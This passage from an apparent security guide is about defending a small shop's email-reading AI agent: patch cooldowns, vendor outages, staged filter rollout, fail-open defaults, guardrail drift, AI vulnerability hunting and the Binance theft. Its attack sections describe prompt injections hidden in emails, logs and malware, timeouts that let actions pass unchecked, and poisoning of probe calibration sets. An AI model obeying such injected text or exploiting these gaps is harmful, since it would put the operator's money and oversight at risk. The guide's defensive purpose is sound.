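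AI's role in the faster attacks is less certain. Rapid7 attributes the change in 2025 to AI and automation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. CyberScoop reported that CISA's directive on how quickly agencies must fix flaws was partly a response to AI. But Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year AI directly caused breaches, and blames most successful intrusions on ordinary human and system failures.

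Garrity's data show no surge in early exploitation either. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as in 2024 and 2025. Of 1,061 flaws people found with AI's help, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. The data end in June, and both AI models and the number of disclosures have grown a good deal since then. The shop would be wise to plan for faster attacks without treating the cause as settled.

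### A simple model of waiting

The two risks can be put into one formula. If a team waits d days before installing a release, its expected loss is

L(d) = p·S(d)·A + E(d)·B

Here p is the chance that the release is malicious, and S(d) is the share of malicious releases that nobody has detected after d days. E(d) is the chance that attackers exploit the old version while the team waits d days. A is the loss from installing a malicious release, and B is the loss from an attack on the old version.

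The figures in this example are invented. Suppose one release in 10,000 is malicious, installing a malicious release would cost $5 million, and 20% of malicious releases are still undetected after a week. Installing a release immediately carries an expected loss of 0.0001 × $5 million, or $500. Waiting a week reduces this to $100, saving $400.

Suppose the old version has a flaw that gives attackers a 0.5% chance each day of breaking in, and a break-in would also cost $5 million. The chance of a break-in during the week is 1 − 0.995^7, or about 3.4%, so the expected loss from waiting is roughly $170,000, compared with a saving of $400. A week's wait would be worthwhile only if the fix had more than a 4% chance of being malicious.

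For a routine update, with no known flaw in the old version, the daily chance of a break-in might be one in a million. Waiting a week then costs about $35 and saves $400. A team that installs 1,000 such updates a year would save about $365,000 overall by waiting.

The same formula can help choose the length of the wait. If most attacks last only hours, the first day brings most of the benefit:

| Extra waiting | Malicious releases still undetected at the end | Loss avoided | Loss added |
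|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 30% | $350 | $5 |
| Days 2 and 3 | 25% | $25 | $10 |
| Days 4 to 7 | 20% | $25 | $20 |
| Days 8 to 14 | 18% | $10 | $35 |

On these figures, the best wait is about a week, but three days gives nearly all of the benefit. Choosing between GitHub's three days and Jurković's seven therefore matters much less than having a working cooldown and exempting urgent fixes from it.

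Nobody knows p or S(d) precisely, and S(d) would rise if everyone waited, because there would be no early victims to notice a malicious release. The losses are easier to change. If the shop's guardrail runs in a container with no keys and no internet connection, a malicious release might cost $5,000 instead of $5 million, and the week's wait would save 40 cents. A team can also lower E(d) without installing anything. For example, SC Media reported that LiteLLM's maintainers suggested a settings change for anyone who couldn't immediately upgrade to fix the database flaw.

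### Routine updates, urgent fixes and new tools

The shop should wait seven days before installing routine updates, and enforce the wait at a proxy if it can run one. It should pin each package by its fingerprint and test that the wait still works whenever it changes its package manager. Once a week, someone can install the updates that have passed the wait, so the pins don't go out of date.

A fix is urgent, and the shop should install it the same day, if attackers can reach the flaw in the shop's own system and are exploiting it or could easily do so. Dependabot and some other tools lift their cooldowns automatically when a security notice appears. This saves time, but insanitybit warns that an attacker could take over a package and then report a flaw in the previous version to make everyone update quickly. Someone should first check that the maintainers' own page describes the flaw and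 names the fixed version. With a 0.5% daily chance of a $5 million loss, an hour's delay for this check adds about $1,000 to the expected loss, compared with $170,000 for waiting a week. Sometimes no exception is needed, because the fix is already in a release that came out more than a week before the notice. A rushed fix can also break the service, so the shop needs a way to go back to the previous version. If the flaw is in a part that outsiders can't reach, the ordinary wait is usually safe.

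A wholly new tool has no old version for attackers to exploit, so waiting costs only the damage from attacks that the tool would have stopped. The shop can estimate this from its decision record. If wrongful refunds run at $500 a month and the filter would stop half of them, a month's delay costs $250, which is low enough to allow plenty of time for a trial. The shop should then install a version that has been public for several weeks. A tool with few users may have had little scrutiny in that time, so reading its code and keeping it away from keys matter more than its age. If attackers are already emptying the refund account, the shop should switch off the agent's refund tool that day rather than rush to install the filter.

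## Putting a new defence into a running system

The shop's filter has passed its trial, and the team has vetted the supplier and picked a release that has been public for several weeks. Switching it on is still risky, because the filter will read every email before the agent does, and a crash or a bad rule could hold up all of them. Waiting before installing new software releases doesn't remove this risk, because many defences also download rules and data several times a day. Files and settings of this kind caused three large outages in 2024 and 2025.

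### Three outages caused by defences

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that watches customers' computers for attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages, starting with its own staff, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out files describing suspicious behaviour for Falcon to look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that these files went through an automatic check but not a staged release.

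The fault had been in the program since February 2024. The definition of a new type of rule listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the program never had to read the 21st input. The test rules accepted any value for it, and so did the first four rules of this type that CrowdStrike sent to customers.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that did check the 21st input. The automatic checker treated the input as present and approved the rule. On customers' machines, the program tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had affected about 8.5 million machines. Many of them crashed again each time they started, so withdrawing the file didn't repair them. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its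 Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

Cloudflare carries traffic for a large number of websites and filters out attacks on the way. One of its filters is a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. A file lists the features, about 60 traits that the model uses to make its prediction. Cloudflare rebuilds the file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network to keep up with new bots.

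According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions on 18 November 2025 filled the file of features used by its bot detection with duplicate entries. The file grew past 200 features, the most the software could load. Cloudflare's newer proxies, the servers that pass requests on to customers' websites, then returned error pages, and ChatGPT was among the services that went down. The older proxies kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked likely bots also blocked real people.

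Cloudflare was updating the database one part at a time, so for a while each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, which ran on other companies' machines, happened to go down too. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors, although Cloudflare later gave the duration as two hours and ten minutes. During the outage, many customers couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that had failed.

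React2Shell, disclosed in early December 2025, is a flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. It let attackers run their own code on a website's server. To catch more of these attacks, Cloudflare began raising the amount of each request its firewall could inspect from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, and released this change gradually. An internal test tool couldn't handle the larger size. At 08:47 UTC on 5 December, staff switched the tool off through a system that changes settings on every server within seconds.

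The tool ran new rules on live traffic before customers got them, a form of shadow mode. Cloudflare had used the same off switch several times, but never on a rule that runs other rules (Cloudflare, 2025). The older proxies skipped the rule as intended, then tried to read its results, which didn't exist. This mistake had been in the code for years. It caused errors for customers who used both the older proxies and a standard set of firewall rules, and who together accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The outage lasted 25 minutes.

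### What the outages had in common

In all three cases, a company sent out rules, data or a setting everywhere at once, although it released its code in stages. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a repair plan from that December, names this as the common factor in its two outages. Data can determine which parts of a program run, and each of these changes triggered an existing fault that earlier inputs had never reached. This includes CrowdStrike's faulty file, which the company's first report stressed was configuration data and "not code".

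A staged release would have limited the damage, though it would not have fixed the faults. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 0.1% of the machines that crashed, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and the failures would have been obvious almost immediately.

Security companies send out rules quickly because attackers move quickly, but Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are rarely necessary. CrowdStrike's rule was meant to gather information about possible new techniques, so an hour's delay would probably have done customers very little harm. Cloudflare had more reason to hurry in December, but it was already releasing its protection against React2Shell in stages. The change that caused the outage only switched off a test tool.

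### What the companies changed

CrowdStrike fixed the immediate faults within weeks. Its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists the extra release stages for rules as completed that August. Customers can now send new rules to test machines before important machines receive them, or keep their machines on one version of the rules. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that the program can detect repeated crashes and automatically put a machine into safe mode. The company says its wider work on reliability will never be finished.

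Cloudflare took longer to finish its repairs. It hadn't completed the changes it planned after its November outage when the December outage happened, and part of the repair work caused another outage on 20 February 2026. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new automatic task for removing blocks of internet addresses that customers had asked Cloudflare to drop. Because of a mistake in the task's request to the database, the database returned every customer's blocks, and the task began deleting them all.

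An engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes, when about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks had gone offline. The rest stayed online because the task worked through the blocks gradually. Recovery was slow because some customers had also lost settings that Cloudflare had to restore on every server. By the report's timeline, full service returned just over five hours after the first block went offline, though its summary gives 6 hours and 7 minutes.

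In spring 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented the November and December outages. A new system called Snapstone releases settings and data gradually, monitors their effect and automatically reverses bad changes. Cloudflare uses Snapstone in most cases, so some changes may still reach the whole network at once. It also set up backup access to 18 important internal services, and more than 200 staff practised using it.

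Both companies say they had completed the specific repairs by 2026. The shop can't inspect such systems, but it can ask its guardrail's supplier how it releases new rules and whether customers can delay them. If the filter downloads its rules separately from its software, the shop should pin both.

### A staged rollout for the shop's filter

Cloudflare requires each team to define in advance how it will recognise success or failure, how a release will spread and what to do if it goes wrong. The shop can do the same on one page. These figures assume 20,000 genuine emails a month and the trial's limit of one wrongly held email in 200:

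| Stage | What happens | What the team measures | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, one day | The filter reads copies of last month's emails, plus some empty, damaged and very long ones | Crashes, and genuine emails it would have held | Any crash, or more than 100 genuine emails held |
| Shadow mode, two weeks | The filter reads copies of live emails and records its decisions, but the agent ignores them | Delay, missing decisions, and genuine emails it would have held | More than 5% of emails take over 5 seconds, any decision is missing without explanation, or more than 1 in 200 genuine emails would have been held |
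| One customer in ten, two weeks | The filter holds suspicious emails for staff | Genuine emails held, and how long they wait | Ten genuine emails held, or any of them waiting more than one working day |
| A quarter of customers, then half, then all, a week each | The same, for more customers | The same, plus the share of ordinary tasks completed | More than 1 in 200 genuine emails held, any waiting over a working day, or task completion down by more than 2 percentage points |

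The replay covers far more ordinary email than the trial did. It also includes the damaged messages because all three outages began with something the software hadn't processed before. In the replay, the team should use exactly the version and settings it plans to install.

Shadow mode can reveal problems that a test set misses. The newest classifier that Cunningham and colleagues ran this way had a refusal rate of 0.050% on production traffic. An earlier two-stage design had a lower rate, 0.036%, but added eight times as much computing, so a company could reasonably prefer either.

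A shadow filter can still break a live service if the two share software, as the December outage at Cloudflare showed. The shop should send the filter a copy of each email and let the agent continue without waiting for its result. Staff also have to read the emails that the filter flags, because a count of flags doesn't distinguish real attacks from false alarms.

Running the filter on emails from one customer in ten for two weeks gives the team about 930 genuine emails. A filter exactly at the limit would hold four or five of them, and would reach ten by chance only about 2% of the time. A filter that held 2% of genuine emails would hold about 19, so it would almost certainly reach ten and trigger the rule. The team can't judge protection at this stage, because only about five malicious emails would arrive if the shop gets 100 a month. Evidence of protection has to come from the earlier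 adaptive test, and the refund limits should stay unchanged.

In the wider stages, the team should compare customers who have the filter with those who don't yet. If a sale brings in many unusual questions, task completion may fall in both groups, and the filter isn't the cause. Once everyone has the filter, the previous month is the best comparison available.

A single switch should restore the previous arrangement, and the team should practise using it before the filter first holds a real email. Cloudflare's staff had a written procedure for the switch they used in December, but had never tried it on that type of rule. The shop's switch should also work when the filter or the gateway has failed. Cloudflare found in February that reversing a setting doesn't undo its effects, so the filter should queue emails and never delete them.

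If an automatic switch turns off the filter whenever it holds too many emails, an attacker can disable the filter by sending hundreds of obvious attacks. The switch should therefore also refer refunds to staff until someone has looked at the queue.

Later changes to the filter's rules should go through the same stages, but faster. The shop gets about 28 emails an hour, so an hour-long trial with one customer in ten would test a new rule on about three emails. Replaying the previous month's emails is more useful at this scale, and takes about an hour if the filter reads six emails a second. When attackers are already exploiting a gap, the team can shorten the later stages but should keep the replay.

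### Failing open or failing closed

After its outages, Cloudflare decided that a system that can't read a new file should first go back to the last version that worked. If that isn't possible, each system fails open (lets traffic through) or closed (blocks it), whichever does less harm. The bot detector now fails open, because letting in a few unwanted bots does less harm than taking a customer's whole website offline.

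When an agent is about to issue a refund, the filter may need to fail closed, so that refunds wait until it is working again. Suppose the filter is down for an hour, and six of the 28 emails the shop gets in that time ask for refunds. If the filter fails closed, those six customers wait a little longer. If it fails open, anyone who notices can send as many malicious emails as they like, and each one that succeeds can cost the shop a refund. Attackers may even have caused the failure, perhaps by sending the filter something it can't process.

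Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, can ask an outside security service to approve an agent's planned actions. Microsoft gave that service one second to answer, and if no answer arrived in time, the agent assumed approval. This default matters because an attacker who could slow the service down, for instance with a very long message, might get an action through unchecked. Documentation from Pangea, which sells such a service, describes the response to a missed deadline as a setting, so customers have reason to check theirs.

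The shop had planned to send every unchecked email to staff. That is safe, but a full day's outage would leave them with about 670 emails. Deciding by action would let the agent keep doing its less dangerous work:

| Action | If the filter is down | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about opening hours or delivery times | Continue | A wrong answer does little harm, provided the agent has no private data or other tools while it writes |
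| Show a logged-in customer their own order | Continue | Ordinary software already limits which orders the agent can open |
| Issue a refund | Stop and pass to staff | The money may be hard to recover, and a short wait costs little |
| Change a delivery address | Stop and pass to staff | A thief could redirect a parcel before anyone notices |

For each action, the team compares the harm from wrongly allowing it with the harm from wrongly blocking it, and asks whether staff could undo the action. The right choice can differ between businesses. A hospital's agent that passes on urgent messages might have to fail open, meaning that messages still go through when the defence stops working, because someone could die if a message were blocked.

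Software outside the model has to enforce these choices. Microsoft (2026) describes a separate product that checks every tool call before it runs, which is a good point to apply such rules. The shop's refund system could require a recorded "pass" from the filter for the email behind each request. If the filter crashes, it records no pass and the system issues no refund, even if nobody has noticed the crash.

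A defence that fails open should also raise an alarm, or it could be off for weeks without anyone noticing. Microsoft advises developers who use its content filter to check that the filter's result contains no error. A program that only looks for the word "blocked" could treat an error as a clean result.

### When defences interfere with one another

Two filters that each work alone can fail together if both rewrite the same text. Suppose the first removes personal details and replaces an order number with a placeholder in brackets. The second then deletes the whole sentence because the brackets look like hidden instructions, so the agent can't identify the customer's order. Filters can also fail if they run in the wrong sequence. If one checks for attacks before another decodes hidden text, the agent may read an instruction that the first filter missed.

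The simplest design lets only one layer change the text and runs the attack check on the final version, exactly as the agent will read it. The other filters can return "pass" or "hold". Their mistakes still add up. Two filters that each hold 0.5% of genuine emails could together hold almost 1%, and the shop's limit is 0.5%.

A working defence can also become ineffective when it is connected to another product. Pangea's service can rewrite dangerous text, but Copilot Studio accepts only a decision to allow or block the whole action. According to Pangea's documentation, a rule set to rewrite text therefore only reports the problem and allows the request when it runs with Copilot Studio. A team that had tested the rule elsewhere would wrongly believe it was protected, so the final tests have to run on the complete system.

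Every outside service that the agent waits for can add to its downtime. If the agent needs a model supplier, a hosted gateway and a guardrail service, and each is unavailable 0.1% of the time at different moments, the agent will be down for about 26 hours a year, compared with about nine if it needed only one of them. The shop avoids some of this risk by running the filter on its own machines. Its second model supplier offers less protection if both suppliers rely on the same network company, because an outage like the one in November could disable both.

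A supplier can also break a working service by changing what it accepts. In April 2026 a customer on Microsoft's support forum found that requests to a DeepSeek model were failing because the service had started rejecting the content filter's policy as invalid. Replacing the filter solved the problem. The shop should keep its filter settings in a form it can reinstall, and know who to call at the supplier.

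### Retesting after a model upgrade

There is little evidence on how often upgrading a model changes a defence's results. The best comes from Shire and Kim's *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), which studied probes that read a model's internal calculations, as the first stage of Anthropic's newer classifiers does. Shire and Kim set each probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later version and left the probe unchanged.

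In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At that rate, the shop would hold about 3,000 genuine emails each month instead of 200, which would cost $15,000 in staff time at $5 each. In one case the false-alarm rate fell by about 95%, but the share of harmful prompts the probe caught also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%.

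The usual accuracy score barely moved in any of these cases, so a team that checked only that score would have missed all 11 changes. The accuracy score measures how reliably the probe scores harmful prompts higher than harmless ones. If an upgrade raises every prompt's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but more harmless prompts cross the probe's alarm threshold.

Many of the larger changes came from turning a raw text predictor into a chat model, which is a bigger step than most customers' upgrades. The main results include four upgrades from one released chat model to the next, and in two of them the false-alarm rate at least doubled or halved. Four cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and all the models were small and open, but the results are enough reason to retest after every upgrade.

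The repair can take little effort. In the nine cases of the study's first phase, Shire and Kim ran a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and reset the alarm threshold, which brought false alarms back to about 1%. But the stored set needs protection, because when they replaced ten of 1,000 harmless prompts with carefully chosen harmful ones, the reset probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

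The shop's filter reads the email itself, so a new agent model wouldn't change which emails it flags. But the upgrade could change how much the filter helps. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for agents, found that one guardrail raised GPT-5.2 Pro's score by 2.8 points and DeepSeek-V3.2's by 7.7. These models come from different companies, so the gap between two versions of the same model may be smaller.

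After a model upgrade, the shop should repeat the full trial with and without the filter, including the adaptive attacks. After a change to the agent's instructions, it should rerun at least the genuine emails and the published attacks. When it adds a tool, it should test it with attacks written specifically for that tool and add a line for it to the table of what happens when the filter is down. The gateway should record which model version answered each request, because otherwise an unannounced upgrade by the supplier could change the results without triggering a retest.

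### Watching for drift and removing old defences

A defence can also become less effective while its operator changes nothing, because attackers and customers change. The Chinese security company Sangfor put a guardrail into service on 30 March 2026 and spent the time until June watching for attacks that got past it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes six kinds of successful attack, including requests in classical Chinese, requests disguised with mathematical symbols, and requests for help with gambling, a category the guardrail hadn't covered. Sangfor trained a new version of the guardrail for each kind.

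Automatic monitors can detect large changes, but a small business may need something more sensitive. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested a monitor on traffic in which the share of attacks rose steadily from zero to 30%. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, but typically only once attacks reached 11.5% of traffic. It also raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs without attacks. About 0.5% of the shop's email is malicious, so attacks could increase tenfold and still be too few to trigger such a monitor.

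The shop can also send its filter a few known attacks each week from a test account. If the number of held emails suddenly drops, the test emails will show whether fewer attacks are arriving or the filter has stopped working. Some of the test attacks should be kept private, so nobody can tune an attack or a poisoned update to avoid them. Shire and Kim found that a private set of labelled harmful prompts exposed tampering that two other checks had missed, although the attackers in their experiment hadn't tried to evade it. Staff should also read a sample of the emails the filter passed, since the test attacks won't include new kinds.

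A defence that still works may no longer be worth its cost. In the earlier example, once the shop sent refunds only to the original card, the filter prevented just $250 of losses a month. If its licence and the time spent on wrongly held emails cost $400 a month, the shop loses $150 a month by keeping the filter, and still has to install its updates and check it for flaws.

A better model is a weak reason to remove a defence. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) notes that a check on database commands may add little if the model already refuses to write destructive ones. But that refusal isn't guaranteed, because it depends on the model, the supplier and the attacker's wording. A simple fixed rule takes almost no resources to keep and will still work after the next upgrade. A filter that uses a lot of resources is a better candidate for removal, if a retest shows that the remaining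 controls keep losses within the accepted limit.

The shop can remove the filter by reversing the rollout. The team first changes the refund system so that it no longer requires a pass from the filter. It then runs the filter in shadow mode for a month and counts the harmful emails that only the filter would have stopped. If that number is acceptable, the team switches the filter off for one customer in ten and then for everyone. Finally, it deletes the filter's software, cancels the filter's accounts and keys, and updates the inventory. These steps are worthwhile even for a tool that seems to do nothing, because Cloudflare's staff wrongly believed that the tool they switched off in December had no effect on customers.

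## Using AI models as defenders

The shop's filter only decides whether to hold an email. AI models can also do much of a security team's work, including finding flaws in code, writing fixes, sorting alerts and investigating incidents. Most of these AI defenders are agents, so a team that adopts one has another AI system to protect.

### What AI defenders do

To find a flaw, an agent reads the code for places where it might fail. It then tries to trigger the failure in an isolated copy of the program, which rules out many wrong guesses. Some agents also write a fix and test it. When an alert arrives, an agent can gather related records, such as recent logins and changed settings, and tell staff how urgent the alert looks. Some agents can also respond, for example by blocking an internet address.

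OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the company's newest security model on 5 November 2026. The model finds flaws, confirms that attackers could exploit them and develops fixes. Only a small number of approved customers can use it at first because it could also help attackers, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). It is part of a wider programme, described in OpenAI's *Daybreak*, that offers defenders $1 billion in credits. Anthropic began a similar programme, Project Glasswing, in April 2026 by giving about 50 partners access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. Google's CodeMender agent writes fixes for open-source software. In October 2025 Google reported that projects had accepted 72 of the agent's fixes in six months, and that a person had checked each one before it was sent.

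### How many of the flaws are real

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on its search for flaws in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
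| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. This is a good result, but the confirmed findings include flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code. The firms had also reviewed only 17% of the possible flaws, prioritising the most serious, so the rest may contain more mistakes. Maintainers were sent 3,225 reports that had no outside review.

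The models are worse at judging how serious a flaw is. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) later compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, and the maintainers put 51.3%. A team that relied on the model's ratings to set priorities would treat many moderate flaws as urgent.

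Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, also doubted the share of findings that Anthropic counted as real. Garrity's first example was Anthropic's public ledger, which then listed 247 findings as withdrawn or duplicate and only 202 as fixed. *About this dashboard* (2026) weakens this evidence by explaining that staff also withdraw an entry when they edit its details and give it a new one. But duplicates were a real problem, and in November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding many more. Garrity's other example was curl, whose lead developer received five findings from Mythos Preview. One was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false.

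The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in June that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, also rejected the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. The ledger partly addresses the complaint about trust. It contains a fingerprint of each finding's details, so when Anthropic publishes them, anyone can check that they haven't changed, although the fingerprint doesn't prove that the finding was right.

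Reports from organisations that fixed their own code are stronger evidence. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mozilla's developers had little reason to spend time on false findings. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs and judged that the rate of false findings was lower than for human testers. But both results come from Anthropic's May report, and partners with disappointing results may be less keen to have them published.

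OpenAI has released less about how often its tools are wrong. It reported that false findings from Codex Security, its agent for checking code, fell by more than 50% during a trial, and that exaggerated severity ratings fell by more than 90%. These figures don't include the starting rates, so if 60% of findings were false at first, almost 30% could still have been false at the end. In the last 30 days of the trial, the agent scanned over 1.2 million code changes and reported 792 critical flaws and 10,561 high-severity ones, according to it-daily.

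Outside tests have mostly measured skill at attacking. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks, and two academic benchmarks measure how well models turn a flaw into a working attack. A model needs some of this skill to confirm that a flaw is dangerous. But the tests don't measure how many flaws a model misses, or how often it raises false alarms in everyday use.

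A clean AI review is not proof that code is safe, because AI tools can miss expensive flaws. The Canadian company Coinkite had used AI tools to review the software in its Coldcard device, which stores the keys to people's bitcoin. The tools missed a flaw in how two parts of the software worked together, and attackers used it to steal over $100 million, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), an AI-written record of the incident. This one case doesn't show how often AI tools miss flaws, and human reviewers miss such flaws too.

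There is much less published evidence about using models to sort alerts and investigate incidents. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone had broken into a customer's email account. This shows that a model can help with such work, but one success without a count of failures doesn't show how reliable the model is.

### How many fixes reach users

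AI has made flaws much easier to find, but people still have to fix them. By November, maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. In May, they had fixed 14% of the high- and critical-severity flaws (75 of an estimated 530). The two groups aren't strictly comparable, and new reports keep arriving, but there is no sign that maintainers are catching up. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down its reporting, since a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average.

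Companies can move faster on their own code because they don't have to wait for volunteers. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans code and proposes fixes, used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. OpenAI assigned more than 250 people to find and fix flaws in its own systems, and treated the work as urgently as an incident. But OpenAI's *Defense Factory* warns that a finding marked "complete" may not have an independently verified fix.

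None of these figures shows what share of AI-written fixes developers accept. Anthropic's 629 is the number of flaws that maintainers fixed, whoever wrote the fix, and neither the 2,100 patches nor Google's 72 comes with a count of rejected ones. A team can track this share for its own code. If developers accept 40 of 50 proposed fixes but reverse eight of those within a month, only 32 of the 50 (64%) were usable.

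Most users, including the shop, will benefit from this work mainly through ordinary updates. Some of these updates will be for security products. Anthropic's list of published flaws includes high-severity ones in ClamAV, a virus scanner, and Suricata, a program that monitors network traffic for attacks.

### How many teams use them

Surveys give very different figures for adoption because they count different things. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by Flashpoint, which sells information about threats. *Arctic Wolf Report Highlights Growing Trust Gap as AI Adoption Accelerates* (SecurityInfoWatch) covers a survey of 1,350 security and IT decision-makers that Sapio Research ran for Arctic Wolf, which sells security monitoring.

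| Sponsor | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flashpoint | Their security team actively uses AI agents for defence | 25% |
| Flashpoint | Their team is running a closed pilot of such agents | 20% |
| Flashpoint | Their team may adopt agents within one to two years | 35% |
| Flashpoint | Their team has no plans to try them | 20% |
| Arctic Wolf | Their organisation uses large language models | 94% |
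| Arctic Wolf | They trust AI with narrow actions, such as blocking a malicious address | 53% |
| Arctic Wolf | AI is central to their security operations strategy | 14% |

The 94% would include a company whose marketing staff use a chatbot to write advertisements and whose security team uses no AI. Flashpoint's 25% covers only agents that are actively part of a team's defences. The short summary above Palmer's article loses this distinction by describing the 25% as teams that have "deployed AI". A team that uses a model to summarise reports but has no agent would count towards the 94% but not the 25%.

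Trusting a tool is also different from using it. In the Arctic Wolf survey, 72% of respondents believed AI was better than people at identifying threats, but only 53% trusted it to block an address. Respondents could sincerely hold both views, because misjudging an address wastes a few minutes, while wrongly blocking one can cut off a customer. Both sponsors would benefit if more companies bought AI defences, but the low figures for use and trust don't obviously serve that interest, which makes them a little more believable.

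### When attackers write the evidence

An AI defender has to read material that attackers have written, including malicious code, suspicious emails and parts of logs. A website's log, for example, records some text that the visitor chose. An attacker can therefore put a prompt injection in the material the defender reads.

In June 2025 the security company Check Point described a piece of malware containing a message meant to make any AI model that analysed the file report it as harmless. Check Point tested the file on two OpenAI models, and the message failed on both. The malware looked like an unfinished experiment, so this is weak evidence of how well models would resist a careful attacker. Adaptive attackers have beaten most published defences against prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine reported that by October 2026 attackers were also hiding prompt injections in phishing emails.

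An attacker might also try to use a defender to harm its owner. If the shop's agent could block any address, someone could try to make it block the company that processes the shop's payments. This attack wouldn't require a flaw in the agent's software, so keeping the software up to date isn't enough to prevent it.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

Attackers can also use a company's AI tools after getting into its systems some other way. In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames a North Korean group, though North Korea denies responsibility. According to Binance's report, as described in AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), an engineer who was looking for a new job had downloaded malicious code in September after an interview with a fake company. On 20 October, the attackers used that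 engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of the systems of two developers who worked on Binance's wallets, which store and move its cryptocurrency. Nine days later, they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to start the theft.

The AI tool was therefore one step in the theft. Constantin (2026) opens *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* by saying that the attackers used the tool to take control of the wallets, but the article's timeline agrees with AsiaOne's. Both articles describe it only as an internal AI tool, so it may not have been a security tool. An AI defender would be at least as useful to an intruder, since it often has access to many machines.

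In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said that the new thing about the attack "is not that the attacker had AI. It is that the victim did." He added that the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad, didn't need a model. Cybore sells a system that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so it stands to benefit from warnings about fake interviews. Segal's point about the tool is fair, but it isn't known whether the attackers could have reached the two developers without it. The case supports limiting what internal AI tools can access more than it supports avoiding them.

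A company should practise cutting off an AI tool's access before it gives the tool any. Binance's staff had to work out new procedures for cancelling permissions during the theft, which slowed them down, and the last unauthorised transfer came almost four hours after the first. Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials linked to the affected engineers, according to Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*. It is also spending more on AI that detects attacks.

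### Admitting an AI defender

The shop has two gaps that an AI defender might fill. Nobody reads its gateway's logs, and staff can cancel the customer-service agent's key only in office hours. Suppliers offer some security models only to selected customers. Even if a supplier approves the shop, the shop still has to decide whether it is ready to use one, a point Kale (2026) makes about such models in *The waitlist is not the control*.

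The team can start by replaying its own past incidents, giving the agent the records as they stood when the first alert arrived, without the notes staff added later. A small shop may have had only a few incidents, so a colleague can stage more, for example by using a test key to issue fake refunds. The team should also replay several ordinary weeks to count false alarms, and plant misleading messages in some of the logs. Even if the agent catches all of 30 incidents, its true miss rate could be as high as 10% by the rule of three, and new kinds of attack may be harder to catch.

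The team should score each kind of decision separately, because overall accuracy can hide dangerous mistakes. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 decisions, of which 990 rate the urgency of an alert and ten suspend an account. If it gets every rating right and every suspension wrong, it is still 99% accurate overall.

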